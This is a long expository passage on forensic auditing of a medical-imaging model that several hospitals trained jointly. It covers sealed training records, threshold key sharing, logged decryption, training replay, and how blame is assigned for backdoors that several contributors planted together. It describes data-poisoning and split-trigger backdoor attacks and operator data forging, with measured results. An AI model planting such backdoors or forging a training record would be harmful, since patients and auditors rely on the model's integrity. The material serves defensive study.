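The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 42 and all numbers wrap around at 97. The hospitals pick two random numbers, say 10 and 5, and calculate

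f(x) = 42 + 10x + 5x²

for x = 1 to 5. The five holders receive 57, 82, 20, 65 and 23. The first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 57 − 3 × 82 + 20 = −55, which wraps around to 42. Two holders can't do this, because for every possible key there is a curve of this type that passes through their two points. Real keys are far longer.

The holders might be two of the hospitals, a regulator, a patients' association and a university. If each independently had a 10% chance of losing its share, there would be a 99.1% chance that at least three shares survived. If each had a 10% chance of being corrupt, there would be a 0.9% chance that three or more could collude.

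Once three holders assemble the key, they can open the whole record. Threshold decryption avoids this by letting them jointly decrypt one file at a time without ever assembling the key. But Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) warn that such a group could decrypt files under MPC without leaving a trace. They propose a form of encryption that prevents the holders from decrypting anything without producing a proof that incriminates them.

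### Leaving a trace of every opening

Ryan's device guards against secret openings by keeping the decryption key inside trusted hardware, where it also stores the latest log root. To open a scan, the arbiter enters a request in the log and gives the device proof that the request is in the log and proof that the log extends the version with the stored root. If both proofs are valid, the device decrypts the scan and stores the new root.

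The log entry can be a hash of the encrypted scan, so that each hospital sees which of its scans the arbiter has opened. It can also be a value that reveals only how many scans the arbiter has opened. Ryan acknowledges that someone could block access to the log or the device, and advises users to treat this as a sign that the agreement has broken down. Users also have to trust whoever makes the device.

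*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, including Ryan, 2023) presents Portex, a system that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) as the device. With 300,000 log entries, a decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and a user could identify an improper decryption within 69 milliseconds. Because researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, Portex can leave part of the key with the user instead of keeping all of it in the hardware.

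Disclosing an inspection immediately can do harm. If Hospital 7 saw that the arbiter had opened 200 of its scans, a guilty employee could start deleting emails. Frankle and colleagues addressed the same problem for court orders for electronic surveillance in the United States. In their design, a judge posts a commitment to each secret order on a public ledger, along with the date on which the secrecy ends. The police then post a commitment to their request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order. The company that hands over the data proves that it supplied only what the order covered. The public can check that everyone followed an order without learning whom it concerned.

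The hospitals' arbiter could post a commitment to each authorisation in the same way. The end date for secrecy is important because temporary secrecy can become permanent. Frankle and colleagues cite a federal judge, Stephen Smith, who found that this happens to many sealed orders because courts forget them.

### An inspection from complaint to closure

Combining these parts, an inspection could run as follows:

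1. **Complaint.** The radiologist's hospital submits the scan, the model's answer and the receipt that came with it. The arbiter checks the receipt and orders all ten hospitals to stop deleting training data.
2. **Authorisation.** Three of the five key holders approve a request that names the incident, the tracing program and the largest number of scans the arbiter may open. The arbiter posts a commitment to the request.
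3. **Approved code.** The program runs on the sealed data inside a TEE or under MPC. It must be on a list that the hospitals agreed before training. Arc enforces this by rejecting any request for a function that is not on its list.
4. **List of suspects.** The program gives the arbiter, and nobody else, the numbers of the suspicious scans. There might be 220 of them, 205 from Hospital 7 and 15 from four other hospitals.
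5. **Opening.** The device decrypts those 220 scans, or 0.022% of the total. The arbiter checks each one against its hash and looks for grey squares and wrong labels.
6. **Hearing.** Hospital 7 sees the evidence, can have its own expert repeat the calculation, and may offer an explanation. The square might be a mark that one of its scanners adds, for instance.
7. **Closure.** The arbiter announces the outcome, destroys the decrypted copies and lifts the ban on deletion. The secrecy of the authorisation ends, and the hospitals compare the number of openings in the log with the number approved.

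Step 2 includes a limit because a badly chosen program or a dishonest complaint could flag half the data. The order of steps 5 to 7 prevents a score alone from bringing public suspicion on Hospital 7. It gives less protection to the patients whose scans the arbiter opens, including the patients in the 15 scans from the other hospitals.

### When a contributor cannot or will not open its data

Arc keeps no copies of the training data, so the hospitals must supply their scans again for an audit. If Hospital 7 supplies altered scans or stops the calculation halfway, the protocol identifies it as the party at fault. This shows only that Hospital 7 did not cooperate, which could be because a disk failed, a routine schedule deleted the scans, or somebody had something to hide.

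The consortium's agreement could treat failure to produce data as a separate breach, with consequences such as suspension and retraining the model without that hospital's scans. The arbiter could then act without finding that the hospital had poisoned the model. But if the penalty for missing data were much lighter than the penalty for poisoning, a guilty hospital would deliberately lose its data.

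Storing encrypted copies with the operator avoids most of this, since the arbiter doesn't need Hospital 7's help. The program that trains the model should decrypt the stored copies with the escrowed key and train on the decrypted scans. Otherwise, Hospital 7 could train on one set of scans and deposit another, or deposit a key that doesn't decrypt them.

If the scans are permanently lost, UTrace could still score them from the compressed gradients, but nobody could inspect them to tell a planted square from an innocent labelling error. A high score might then justify retraining the model without Hospital 7's data, though it would be a weak basis for an accusation.

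### Replaying the training

The inspection so far covers only the hospitals, but the operator could also have planted the backdoor. An independent auditor can test this by replaying the training from the record with the same starting parameters, scans, order and random seeds.

If the replayed model ignores the grey square, the scans that the hospitals committed to did not produce the backdoor. That result clears all ten hospitals and moves suspicion to the operator, or to someone who broke into its machines. If the replay instead reproduces the deployed model exactly, the operator followed the record, and the cause is in the recorded scans, code or settings.

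The auditor can also replay the training without Hospital 7's scans. If the backdoor still appears, those scans were not necessary for it. This is strong evidence in Hospital 7's favour, although Hospital 7 and another hospital could each have supplied enough poison to create the backdoor alone.

Even when the match is exact, an operator who chose the order of the scans could have planted a backdoor through that order alone. Arc guards against this by having the servers jointly generate the training randomness and commit to it.

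*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to settle a dispute over a replay of training. The operator and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of training, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need at most 14 comparisons to find the first one on which they disagree. A judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to determine which side is wrong. An operator who refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed fails the audit, and the judge can penalise an auditor who raised a false alarm.

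### Checking each step as it happens

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method for checking the operator during training. After a step, the operator sends the auditor the new parameters and the batch it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step from the previous checkpoint, but only for the last layers of the model, which is up to three times faster than the original step. If the result is too far from the operator's, the operator must have used other data or taken extra steps.

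Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When they poisoned 10% of a batch but declared a clean one, the distance rose noticeably in three of the models. In the fourth, they had to poison 50% of the batch or check more layers to see the change. Hiding three poisoned steps more than tripled the distance. Seddik and colleagues report how much the distance grew, but not how often the check would reject an honest step. The method also needs identical hardware on both sides, and it does not suit low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the last layers unchanged.

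Proof-of-Training-Steps can catch an operator who trains on something other than the declared batch. It can't catch Hospital 7, because the auditor's result will still match if the declared batch contains the grey squares. The auditor also has to see the batch, so for the hospitals the auditor would have to be a program inside a TEE.

### Whether an operator can forge the record

In 2022, Thudi and colleagues showed how an operator might use an attack called data forging to deny having used certain data. The operator keeps the real checkpoints but replaces every logged batch that contains any of that data with a different batch that has nearly the same gradient. An auditor who repeats the training step with the replacement batch gets almost the recorded parameters and may attribute the difference to rounding.

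Its success depends on how large honest differences are, which Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured. They repeated individual steps for a small classifier of handwritten digits and recorded the distance between the original and the repeated parameters:

| Settings | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
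| Usual settings | about 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed order of operations | 0 | about 10⁻⁶ |

Under the usual settings, the software runs quick speed tests and picks whichever routine is fastest at that moment, so repeated runs do not match exactly, even on the same GPU.

When Suliman and colleagues forged a batch by replacing every example in it, the error was at least 10,000 times their largest honest error at standard precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, it was still about 100 times larger. A perfect forgery would need a different batch with the same gradient. In theory, infinitely many such batches may exist, but almost all contain impossible pixel values or labels. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

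Replacing a single example is easier. The error was sometimes about as small as an honest one and sometimes nearly 100,000 times larger. It was smallest when the model had already learned the example well, because the example's gradient was then close to zero. This suggests a scan with a grey square would be easy to remove from the later part of the log. But training reuses each scan in every pass, so the forger would also have to replace it in the early passes, when its gradient was large.

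The hospitals can make forging harder still by requiring the operator to send them a hash of every batch during training. The attack depends on the operator being able to choose the replacement batches after training, but a batch substituted then would not match the hash already sent.

### Getting the same result on different machines

Researchers disagree about how much error an auditor should accept. Baluta and colleagues argue for none, because computers are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the auditor lacks the original hardware, though they accept that it may be necessary for medical models. A nonzero tolerance is hard to choose. An auditor who replayed the digit classifier on one GPU might set the limit at 10⁻⁸, and would then wrongly blame an operator whose honest run on a different GPU model had an error of 10⁻⁶.

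The differences arise because computers round after every addition and different GPUs add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the last digits of the result. Srivastava and colleagues' method calculates with extra digits and regularly rounds them away, which usually removes the differences.

Two nearly equal results can round to different numbers if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the operator's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The operator therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down. Copying the operator's rounding direction would cause an error if the operator had 1.9999 and the auditor 2.0001, because the operator would round up to 2 and the auditor would round up to 3. When a result is that close to a whole number, the operator records no direction and both round to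 the nearest whole number.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical parameters for the language model GPT-2 and for ResNet-50, an image classifier about twice the size of the hospitals' model. Identical parameters have identical hashes, so the search for the disputed step works without a tolerance.

A replay still takes as much computation as training the model again, and the auditor needs the scans. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, avoid both requirements with ZKAudit. The operator publishes commitments to the data and the model, along with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the model. Anyone can check a proof in about ten milliseconds. Producing one took at least 47.5 seconds per image in one test, so a single pass through a million scans would take about 18 months on one machine.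 The total cost was as low as $108 for an image classifier, but it would be much higher at the hospitals' scale. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data. The proof would still be valid if Hospital 7's scans had grey squares.

### Which parts exist

Arc, Portex, ZKAudit and the replay method of Srivastava and colleagues all exist as research software with measured running times. Proof-of-Training-Steps has been tested only on small models. Frankle and colleagues showed that their cryptography could handle the workload of the US federal courts. In 2018, their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, said the team was exploring whether to work with individual federal judges on a prototype for actual use.

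The inspection procedure as a whole remains a proposal. No published system appears to combine a sealed training record, shared keys, logged openings and replay for a group of contributors. The parts also depend on different assumptions. Arc works on data split into shares, Portex relies on trusted hardware, and ZKAudit has an operator who sees everything, so combining them would take more than connecting existing programs.

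### Retention against deletion

Data-protection law may require a sealed record to be deleted before anyone needs to inspect it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, and in many circumstances it lets people have their data erased. Encryption does not remove these duties for anyone who can obtain the key. An exception for data needed for a legal claim would probably cover the scans in an inspection that had already begun, but it is much less clear that it would cover a million scans kept for years in case something went wrong.

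If Abtahi and colleagues' estimates of detection times are right, a record that the hospitals deleted after six months would be gone before most investigations started.

The hospitals could keep different items for different periods. If every scan has its own key, destroying a key makes only that scan unreadable. The scan's hash can stay in the log, so the Merkle tree remains intact. If the hospital also destroys the random number that it mixed into the hash, nobody can use the hash to test whether a particular patient was in the training set. The hospital would also have to delete the scan's compressed gradients, since they contain information about the patient's data.

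If patients withdrew just 1% of the scans, about 63% of the batches would lose at least one of their 100 scans, so nobody could replay the training from beginning to end. An auditor could still check the other 37% of the steps, but only with checkpoints from before and after each one. Saving a checkpoint after every step would take 440 gigabytes per pass through the data, compared with 440 megabytes for the original ten checkpoints.

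A patient may also want the scan's influence removed from the model, which could require unlearning. The operator would then have to keep the old version under seal, because an earlier incident can only be traced in the version that caused it. Suliman and colleagues point out that a forged record would also let an operator claim to have removed someone's data without retraining.

Finally, Hospital 7 could delete its poisoned scans and claim that patients had exercised their right to deletion. The log should therefore record the date and reason for every deletion, and someone outside the hospital should confirm each patient's request. If 200 scans disappeared from one hospital in the week after the complaint, the arbiter would at least know which deletions to investigate first.

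## Backdoors split across several contributors

The earlier examples had one guilty hospital. Suppose now that Hospitals 7 and 8 both supplied malignant scans that had the grey square and were labelled "benign". An auditor who replays the training without Hospital 7's scans still gets a model with the backdoor, and the same happens without Hospital 8's, so both hospitals look innocent when the auditor tests them one at a time.

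### Copies, parts and accounts

In the simplest case, every guilty contributor uses the same complete trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), most backdoor attacks on federated learning work this way.

Attackers can also split the trigger. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack in which each of several clients adds only one part of the trigger to its data. The attackers later use the whole trigger against the finished model. Four hospitals might each mark scans with a different quarter of the grey square. No hospital would hold a scan with the whole square, so searching their scans for it would find nothing. The paper reports that the whole trigger worked better than any of its parts, even though it never appeared in training.

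One attacker may also act through several accounts. Jia and colleagues allow for malicious clients that are either fake or genuine but taken over by an attacker. Ten hospitals that know each other would probably notice a fake one joining them. But an intruder could steal three hospitals' keys, or a company that processes scans for all three could mark the scans. Tracing would then correctly lead to the three accounts, even though the hospitals were victims. The training record might help by suggesting a common source, because plain hashes of the same marked file would match across hospitals. Commitments that mix in a random number would not match, so the arbiter would have to open them first.

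### Two small games

Leave-one-out attribution measures a contributor's responsibility by how much the result changes when its data is removed. Let v(S) be 1 if training on data from group S and the eight honest hospitals produces the backdoor, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the backdoor requires 150 marked scans.

If Hospitals 7 and 8 each supplied 200 scans, either hospital's scans are enough to create the backdoor. Removing one hospital leaves the backdoor in place, so leave-one-out assigns no responsibility to either. If they each supplied 100, the backdoor needs both hospitals' scans. Leave-one-out then assigns full responsibility to each hospital, because removing either one eliminates the backdoor.

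The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, instead averages a contributor's blame over every order in which the contributors could join the training. In each order, a contributor is blamed for whatever changes when it joins. If either hospital is enough to create the backdoor, the first to join gets all the blame, and if the backdoor needs both, the last to join does. Each hospital is first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so its Shapley value is one half in both cases.

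| Marked scans from each hospital | v(7 alone) | v(8 alone) | v(both) | Leave-one-out blame for each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, whereas the leave-one-out figures add up to zero in the first game and two in the second. However, an arbiter can't tell from a Shapley value of one half which game the hospitals were in. In the second game, but not the first, each hospital can truthfully say that its data alone would have done no harm. To tell the games apart, the arbiter needs the results for each hospital alone.

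Many real cases probably lie between the two games. Suppose either hospital's scans alone produce a backdoor that works on 60% of marked scans, and both together produce one that works on 90%. Leave-one-out then assigns 30 percentage points to each hospital and leaves 30 unassigned. The Shapley value assigns 45 to each, the average of 60 for joining first and 30 for joining second.

Extra accounts distort both leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. If one attacker controls four accounts, each with enough poison to create the backdoor alone, every account gets a leave-one-out score of zero and a Shapley value of one quarter. An arbiter who accused only accounts with more than one third of the blame would accuse none of them, although one party caused the whole backdoor. The arbiter therefore has to group accounts controlled by the same party before dividing the blame.

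### The cost of the Shapley value

For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The formula requires the result for every possible group. Ten hospitals form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, so an exact calculation would take about a thousand training runs. It would take about a million for 20 contributors and about 10^30 for 100. The auditor may also have to repeat each run several times, because chance alone can change the outcome.

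Sampling random orders makes the calculation feasible for large groups. If each contributor's effect lies between 0 and 1, averaging over 100 orders gives a typical error of at most about 0.05. That takes up to 10,000 runs for 100 contributors and up to 1,000 for ten hospitals, though for ten hospitals the exact calculation takes barely more.

### Whether one part of a trigger is harmless

A hospital that supplied a quarter of the square trigger might argue that its part alone could not have fooled the model. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested whether the parts of a split trigger work separately. They trained image classifiers with 100 simulated clients and compared the results when four attackers each used one part of a trigger and when the same four each used the whole trigger.

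When the attackers had trained the model on separate parts of the trigger, the most effective part worked 86% as often as the whole trigger in the median model. When they had trained it on the whole trigger, a single part worked only 19% as often. Of the 60 models trained on parts, 19 responded to one part at least 80% of the time, and none needed all four. Split training had therefore planted several triggers that each partly worked, and the hospital's argument would usually fail if its part was the most effective one.

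Lian and colleagues tested the parts on models that all four attackers had poisoned together, so this result does not quite show what each contributor's data would have done alone. A hospital's mark may work in the joint model even if its own scans would have been too few to plant it. In their experiments, going from one attacker to several, all with the whole trigger, raised the attack's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. The arbiter could check a particular hospital by replaying the training with that hospital's scans but not the other suspects'.

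The same experiments cast doubt on the advantage that Xie and colleagues claimed for splitting. That claim came from comparing four attackers who used parts of the trigger with one who used all of it, so the number of attackers changed as well as the trigger. Lian and colleagues repeated one of Xie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 photographs. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the four attackers with parts retained 8.5 points more success than the single attacker, but four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more. A single attacker who submitted poison four times came within 6.1 points of those four. A model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how many people were involved.

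Splitting the trigger also did not help attackers get past three defences that filter clients' updates. On CIFAR-10, attacks with the whole trigger succeeded 9% to 28% of the time against these filters, compared with 3% to 9% for attacks that split it. All these results are for small visible marks on images and may not apply to other kinds of trigger, such as one made up of several phrases in a doctor's notes.

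The finding suggests that the radiologist could also erase the square one part at a time and submit each version that still fools the model as a separate incident. Each part might then lead to the hospital that supplied it. This would need testing, because Rose and colleagues divided poisoned examples among contributors in their UTrace experiments, but each example contained the whole trigger.

### Why removing one contributor fails

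Rose and colleagues prove that even perfect unlearning, meaning retraining from scratch without a contributor's data, can fail when just two contributors have the same poison. In their simplified setting, every contributor's dataset is either clean or poisoned. If α is the share of clean data, training minimises

α · L(clean) + (1 − α) · L(poisoned)

where L is the loss. Suppose that some model achieves the lowest possible loss on both kinds of data. That model is then the best one for every α between 0 and 1, however little poison there is. A backdoor fits this condition if the trigger never occurs in clean data, because a large enough model can treat marked and unmarked scans differently.

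With eight honest hospitals and two poisoned ones, α is 0.8. Removing one poisoned hospital raises α to about 0.89 and leaves the best models unchanged. Only removing both raises α to 1, after which nothing in the training data supports the backdoor.

The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model, but real training may not pick up a backdoor from very few examples, as in the game where each hospital supplied 100 marked scans. Where the assumption holds, the proof shows that more exact unlearning would not solve the problem.

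Approximate unlearning copes better with duplicated poison than perfect retraining does. The unlearning audit for multi-party computation trains the model towards equal probabilities on Hospital 7's scans, which also counteracts Hospital 8's poison. In Rose and colleagues' idealised version of the audit, if two hospitals each supplied half the poison and the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, unlearning one hospital would lower that to about 0.75. The loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.29, which is still easy to see, whereas perfect retraining would leave it at 0.01.

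### UTrace with one to four guilty contributors

At any checkpoint, UTrace's score for a scan depends only on the gradients of the scan and the incident. A copy of the scan at another hospital does not directly lower the score, so Hospitals 7 and 8 would both score highly. Copies can still affect the score indirectly by changing how the model develops between checkpoints.

For the same reason, the score does not distinguish between the two games. It would be equally high whether a hospital's marked scans were enough on their own, were enough only when combined with another hospital's, or made no difference.

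Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with one to four guilty contributors out of ten, splitting the poisoned CIFAR-10 images randomly among the guilty ones. The table shows the share of guilty contributors that each method identified.

| Attack | UTrace, 1 guilty | UTrace, 2 guilty | UTrace, 3 guilty | UTrace, 4 guilty | Unlearning audit, 4 guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 100% |
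| Subpopulation | 72% | 63% | 47% | 24% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50% | 19% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35% | 26% | 16% | 0.2% | 9.4% |

UTrace remained reliable only for BadNets. For the other three attacks, it mostly or entirely failed to identify the four attackers who split the backdoor. The unlearning audit did slightly better than UTrace on BadNets and Sleeper Agent, so UTrace is not always the better choice when several contributors are guilty.

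Despite its success with BadNets, the audit flagged none of the four attackers when they added heavy label noise to their poisoned data, while UTrace still flagged 95%. In a test with 20 contributors, eight of whom shared a subpopulation attack, UTrace flagged at least 60% of the attackers and the audit flagged no one.

### Good rankings, few accusations

In the Witches' Brew test with four attackers, UTrace flagged nobody, but an attacker came first in its ranking every time. Rose and colleagues score the whole ranking by average precision. For each attacker, they calculate the share of attackers among the contributors ranked at or above that attacker, then average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of ten contributors, four of them attackers, scores about 0.53 on average. UTrace scored 0.91, about what it would get if the attackers ranked first, second, third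 and sixth.

A ranking only requires guilty contributors to score higher than innocent ones, whereas an accusation requires them to exceed a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, five poisoned scans that scored 0.9 each gave Hospital 7 a top-32 average of 0.31, compared with 0.20 for an honest hospital. With a threshold of 0.30, UTrace would accuse it. If Hospital 7 had only three of those scans and Hospital 8 the other two, their averages would be

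(3 × 0.9 + 29 × 0.2) / 32 ≈ 0.27

(2 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2) / 32 ≈ 0.24

The two hospitals would rank first and second, but UTrace would flag neither. If both had all five scans, each would score 0.31 and UTrace would flag both. Dividing the poison between contributors can therefore keep UTrace from flagging them, but giving each a full copy does not.

In the Witches' Brew tests, each of four attackers still had about 125 poisoned images, more than enough to fill the top 32. But the 32 highest scores from 125 images are usually lower than the 32 highest from 500. Rose and colleagues also standardise the scores before applying the threshold. If the standardisation compares each contributor with the others, several high scores make each one look less exceptional.

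Lowering the threshold would catch more guilty contributors but also accuse more innocent ones. If the arbiter already has good evidence of poisoning, it is safer to inspect the hospitals in order of rank and punish only those where it finds poison. With a ranking like the one above, stopping at the first clean hospital would miss the guilty hospital in sixth place, though it would require fewer inspections.

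### Excluding the whole group

Sometimes tracing can only narrow the source of the poison to a group. FLForensics, for example, flags whole clusters of clients with similar scores. Suppose the suspects are Hospitals 5 to 8 and only one is guilty.

If the consortium excludes all four and retrains, the backdoor should disappear, whether or not the poison was duplicated among them. The three innocent hospitals lose access to the model, and their patients lose its benefits. The remaining six hospitals lose 40% of the training data if all ten contributed equally. Hospitals with similar patients often end up in the same cluster, so excluding all four could also remove most of the scans of one kind of tumour.

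The consortium could instead retrain without the group's data but let all four hospitals keep using the model. This protects patients from the backdoor without punishing anyone, though the new model may still be less accurate for patients like those at the four hospitals.

### Making the group pay

Under joint liability, every member of the group pays for the harm. In many legal systems, an injured patient can claim the full amount from any one member. This helps the patient, who cannot know which hospital was at fault, but it harms innocent members, especially the one with the most money.

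Joint liability is supposed to make every hospital careful, but some may free ride on the others' care. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that when nobody can observe team members' individual effort, controlling free riding requires payments that do not balance the budget, so some of the money has to leave the team. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains the proof in detail.

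Suppose each of the ten hospitals must spend $60,000 to check its scans properly, and the model loses $100,000 in value for each hospital that skips the check. Checking is worthwhile for the group, but if the hospitals share the model's value equally, a hospital that skips the check saves $60,000 and loses only $10,000.

Each hospital would be deterred only if it lost at least $60,000 when the value falls by $100,000. Since nobody knows who skipped the check, all ten would have to pay, for a total of $600,000. The drop in value accounts for only $100,000 of that, so the other $500,000 has to go outside the consortium. Border shows that no rule for dividing exactly what the team produces can avoid this problem, even with unequal shares.

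Each hospital could deposit a little over $60,000, and all of them would forfeit their deposits to an outsider if a backdoor or serious defect appears. The operator should not receive the money, because it would then profit from incidents that it might be able to cause.

In Border's model, the result depends only on how much effort the members make. A medical model can fail even when everyone has been careful, and all ten hospitals would then forfeit their deposits. Border's model also assumes that members care only about their own money and effort. An attacker who wanted to hurt the other nine hospitals could plant a backdoor at Hospital 7 and cost them a total of $540,000.

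*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract for teams whose members dislike risk, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor. It can produce efficient effort in more situations than any other contract that keeps all the money within the team. But if one of ten hospitals was careless, this contract would punish eight or nine innocent ones, and the hospital that escaped would gain what the others lost.

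Tracing makes collective penalties less wasteful even when it cannot identify a single culprit. If it reliably narrowed the suspects to two hospitals, a careless hospital would know it would be one of them. Deposits of $60,000 from those two would be enough, and only one innocent hospital would pay. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) similarly finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when only their joint output is visible.

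### Inspecting further

Further inspection is slower but can spare the innocent members of the group. The auditor would first have to check that the backdoor disappears when all four suspects are left out. If it doesn't, the group is incomplete or the cause lies elsewhere. The auditor can then replay the training with every combination of the four hospitals' data, always including the data from the other six. That takes 16 runs instead of the 1,024 for all ten hospitals. The results would show which hospitals' scans were enough to create the backdoor on their own and which worked only together, and the arbiter could use them to calculate the four Shapley values.

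The arbiter can also open the highest-scoring scans from each suspect, but this compromises the privacy of patients, most of them at innocent hospitals. If the arbiter opened 50 scans from each of the four hospitals and only Hospital 7 was guilty, 150 of the 200 scans would come from innocent hospitals. Opening Hospital 7's scans first would not avoid this, because finding poison there would not rule out an accomplice.

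## Telling deliberate poisoning from honest defects

CalTrain, the tracing system built on trusted hardware, linked one wrong face match to both poisoned images and ordinary pictures of women whom the public VGG-Face dataset had mislabelled as the actor A.J. Buckley. Gu and colleagues then checked the 1,000 images labelled as Buckley in that dataset and found that 49.7% showed him, 24.3% were plainly mislabelled and 26.0% were no longer online. About a third of the images they could still open were mislabelled.

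Gu and colleagues blame both the poison and the mislabelled images for the error. But the poison could evidently cause such errors alone, because another of their lookups returned only poisoned images. Retraining without the mislabelled images would show whether they contributed to the error, but not whether somebody had planted them.

### Six explanations for the same scans

Suppose the arbiter finds that Hospital 7's suspicious scans have grey squares and wrong labels. There are at least six possible explanations, and most of the evidence that distinguishes them is outside the model.

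| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital poisoned the model | Orders from managers, a motive, efforts to hide the changes | Managers reported the fault themselves |
| A rogue employee did | Edits from one login, outside that person's duties | Similar edits from many logins over several years |
| An intruder did | Unfamiliar logins, malware, a stolen key | The squares are older than the break-in |
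| An upstream supplier sent poisoned data | The same altered files at the supplier's other customers | Hashes show that the files arrived without squares |
| Somebody made a labelling error | A faulty form or export setting, similar errors on unmarked scans | Wrong labels only on scans that somebody had edited |
| The patients or equipment are unusual | Biopsies confirm the labels, and the scanner adds the square | The original files have no square |

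The arbiter could start with the originals in the hospital's archive. If they have no square, a person or program added it before the upload, and the scanner did not cause it. If they do have it, the arbiter should look at the scanner and at whoever had access to the archive.

Investigators would need evidence from emails, access rights or witnesses to determine whether a hospital's director ordered the poisoning or an employee acted alone. An intruder who uses an employee's password is also hard to distinguish from that employee, unless the login came from an unusual place or at a time when the employee was elsewhere.

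Shan and colleagues note that training data often pass through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers, so the poison may come from an upstream supplier, who is easy to overlook. Honest users of that supplier's data may not notice the poisoning. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents flagged the poisoning of a dataset in only 6% of 450 runs, and prompting them to be critical did not help. The study tested AI agents rather than hospital staff, but its result suggests that using a poisoned source is weak evidence of complicity.

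Software that finds errors in data can't settle whether a defect was deliberate either. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) notes that it typically identifies potential errors, not their root causes, and that several mechanisms can produce the same error. Concealment is more informative. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) points out that poisoning attacks usually try to evade detection, whereas realistic data errors are often systematic and need not be hard to see. A square faded until it was barely visible would therefore be more suspicious than an obvious one.

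### Thirty-two images with one mark and one wrong label

Suppose a classifier distinguishes ten diagnoses, and 32 of a hospital's images share a small mark and the same wrong label. If 2% of labels are wrong at random and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the chance that all 32 images have that particular label is

(0.02 / 9)³² ≈ 10⁻⁸⁵

This rules out independent random errors, but not honest errors with a shared cause. A scanner might stamp every image from one clinic, and an export setting might give all of those images the same label. A labelling company could cause the same pattern if its software added the mark and filled in a wrong default label. The 32 errors would then not be independent, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities.

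An attack and a systematic fault of this sort would both produce the pattern almost every time, so the pattern barely helps to tell them apart. If the arbiter had good reason to think such a fault ten times as likely as an attack before seeing the images, the fault would still be about ten times as likely afterwards.

In the collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches appeared only in images of benign lesions. This pattern was even less likely to arise by chance. If the patches had fallen on images at random, its probability would be below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, yet no attack was involved.

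The calculation also assumes that the 32 images are the only ones with the mark. A search like CalTrain's, which covers only one label, would miss marked images with correct labels. If the hospital had 14,400 marked images, random errors alone would put about 32 of them in that wrong class. The arbiter should have a program count the mark across all the sealed data, including data from other hospitals that use the same scanner or labelling company.

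### What the model's behaviour reveals

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues illustrate why a planted trigger can be hard to tell from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". Adding a tennis ball to a picture similarly pushed a model trained on unaltered data towards "tennis ball".

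Khaddaj and colleagues' method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. They reason that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to spare it. This is sensible for repairing a model, but if the consortium used the method to assign blame, it would accuse whoever supplied the strongest shortcut, which could be a hospital that put calibration patches on its benign images.

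*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied such "natural trojans" in its TrojAI programme. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* how researchers searched traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would cause consistent errors. The planted triggers worked almost every time, but none of the small patches found on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger.

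A trigger that works reliably is therefore some evidence that someone planted it, but an 80% success rate would be a poor threshold for an accusation. The coloured patches made the skin classifier miss 80.9% of malignant images, although nobody had planted that weakness. An attacker could also choose a trigger that works less often.

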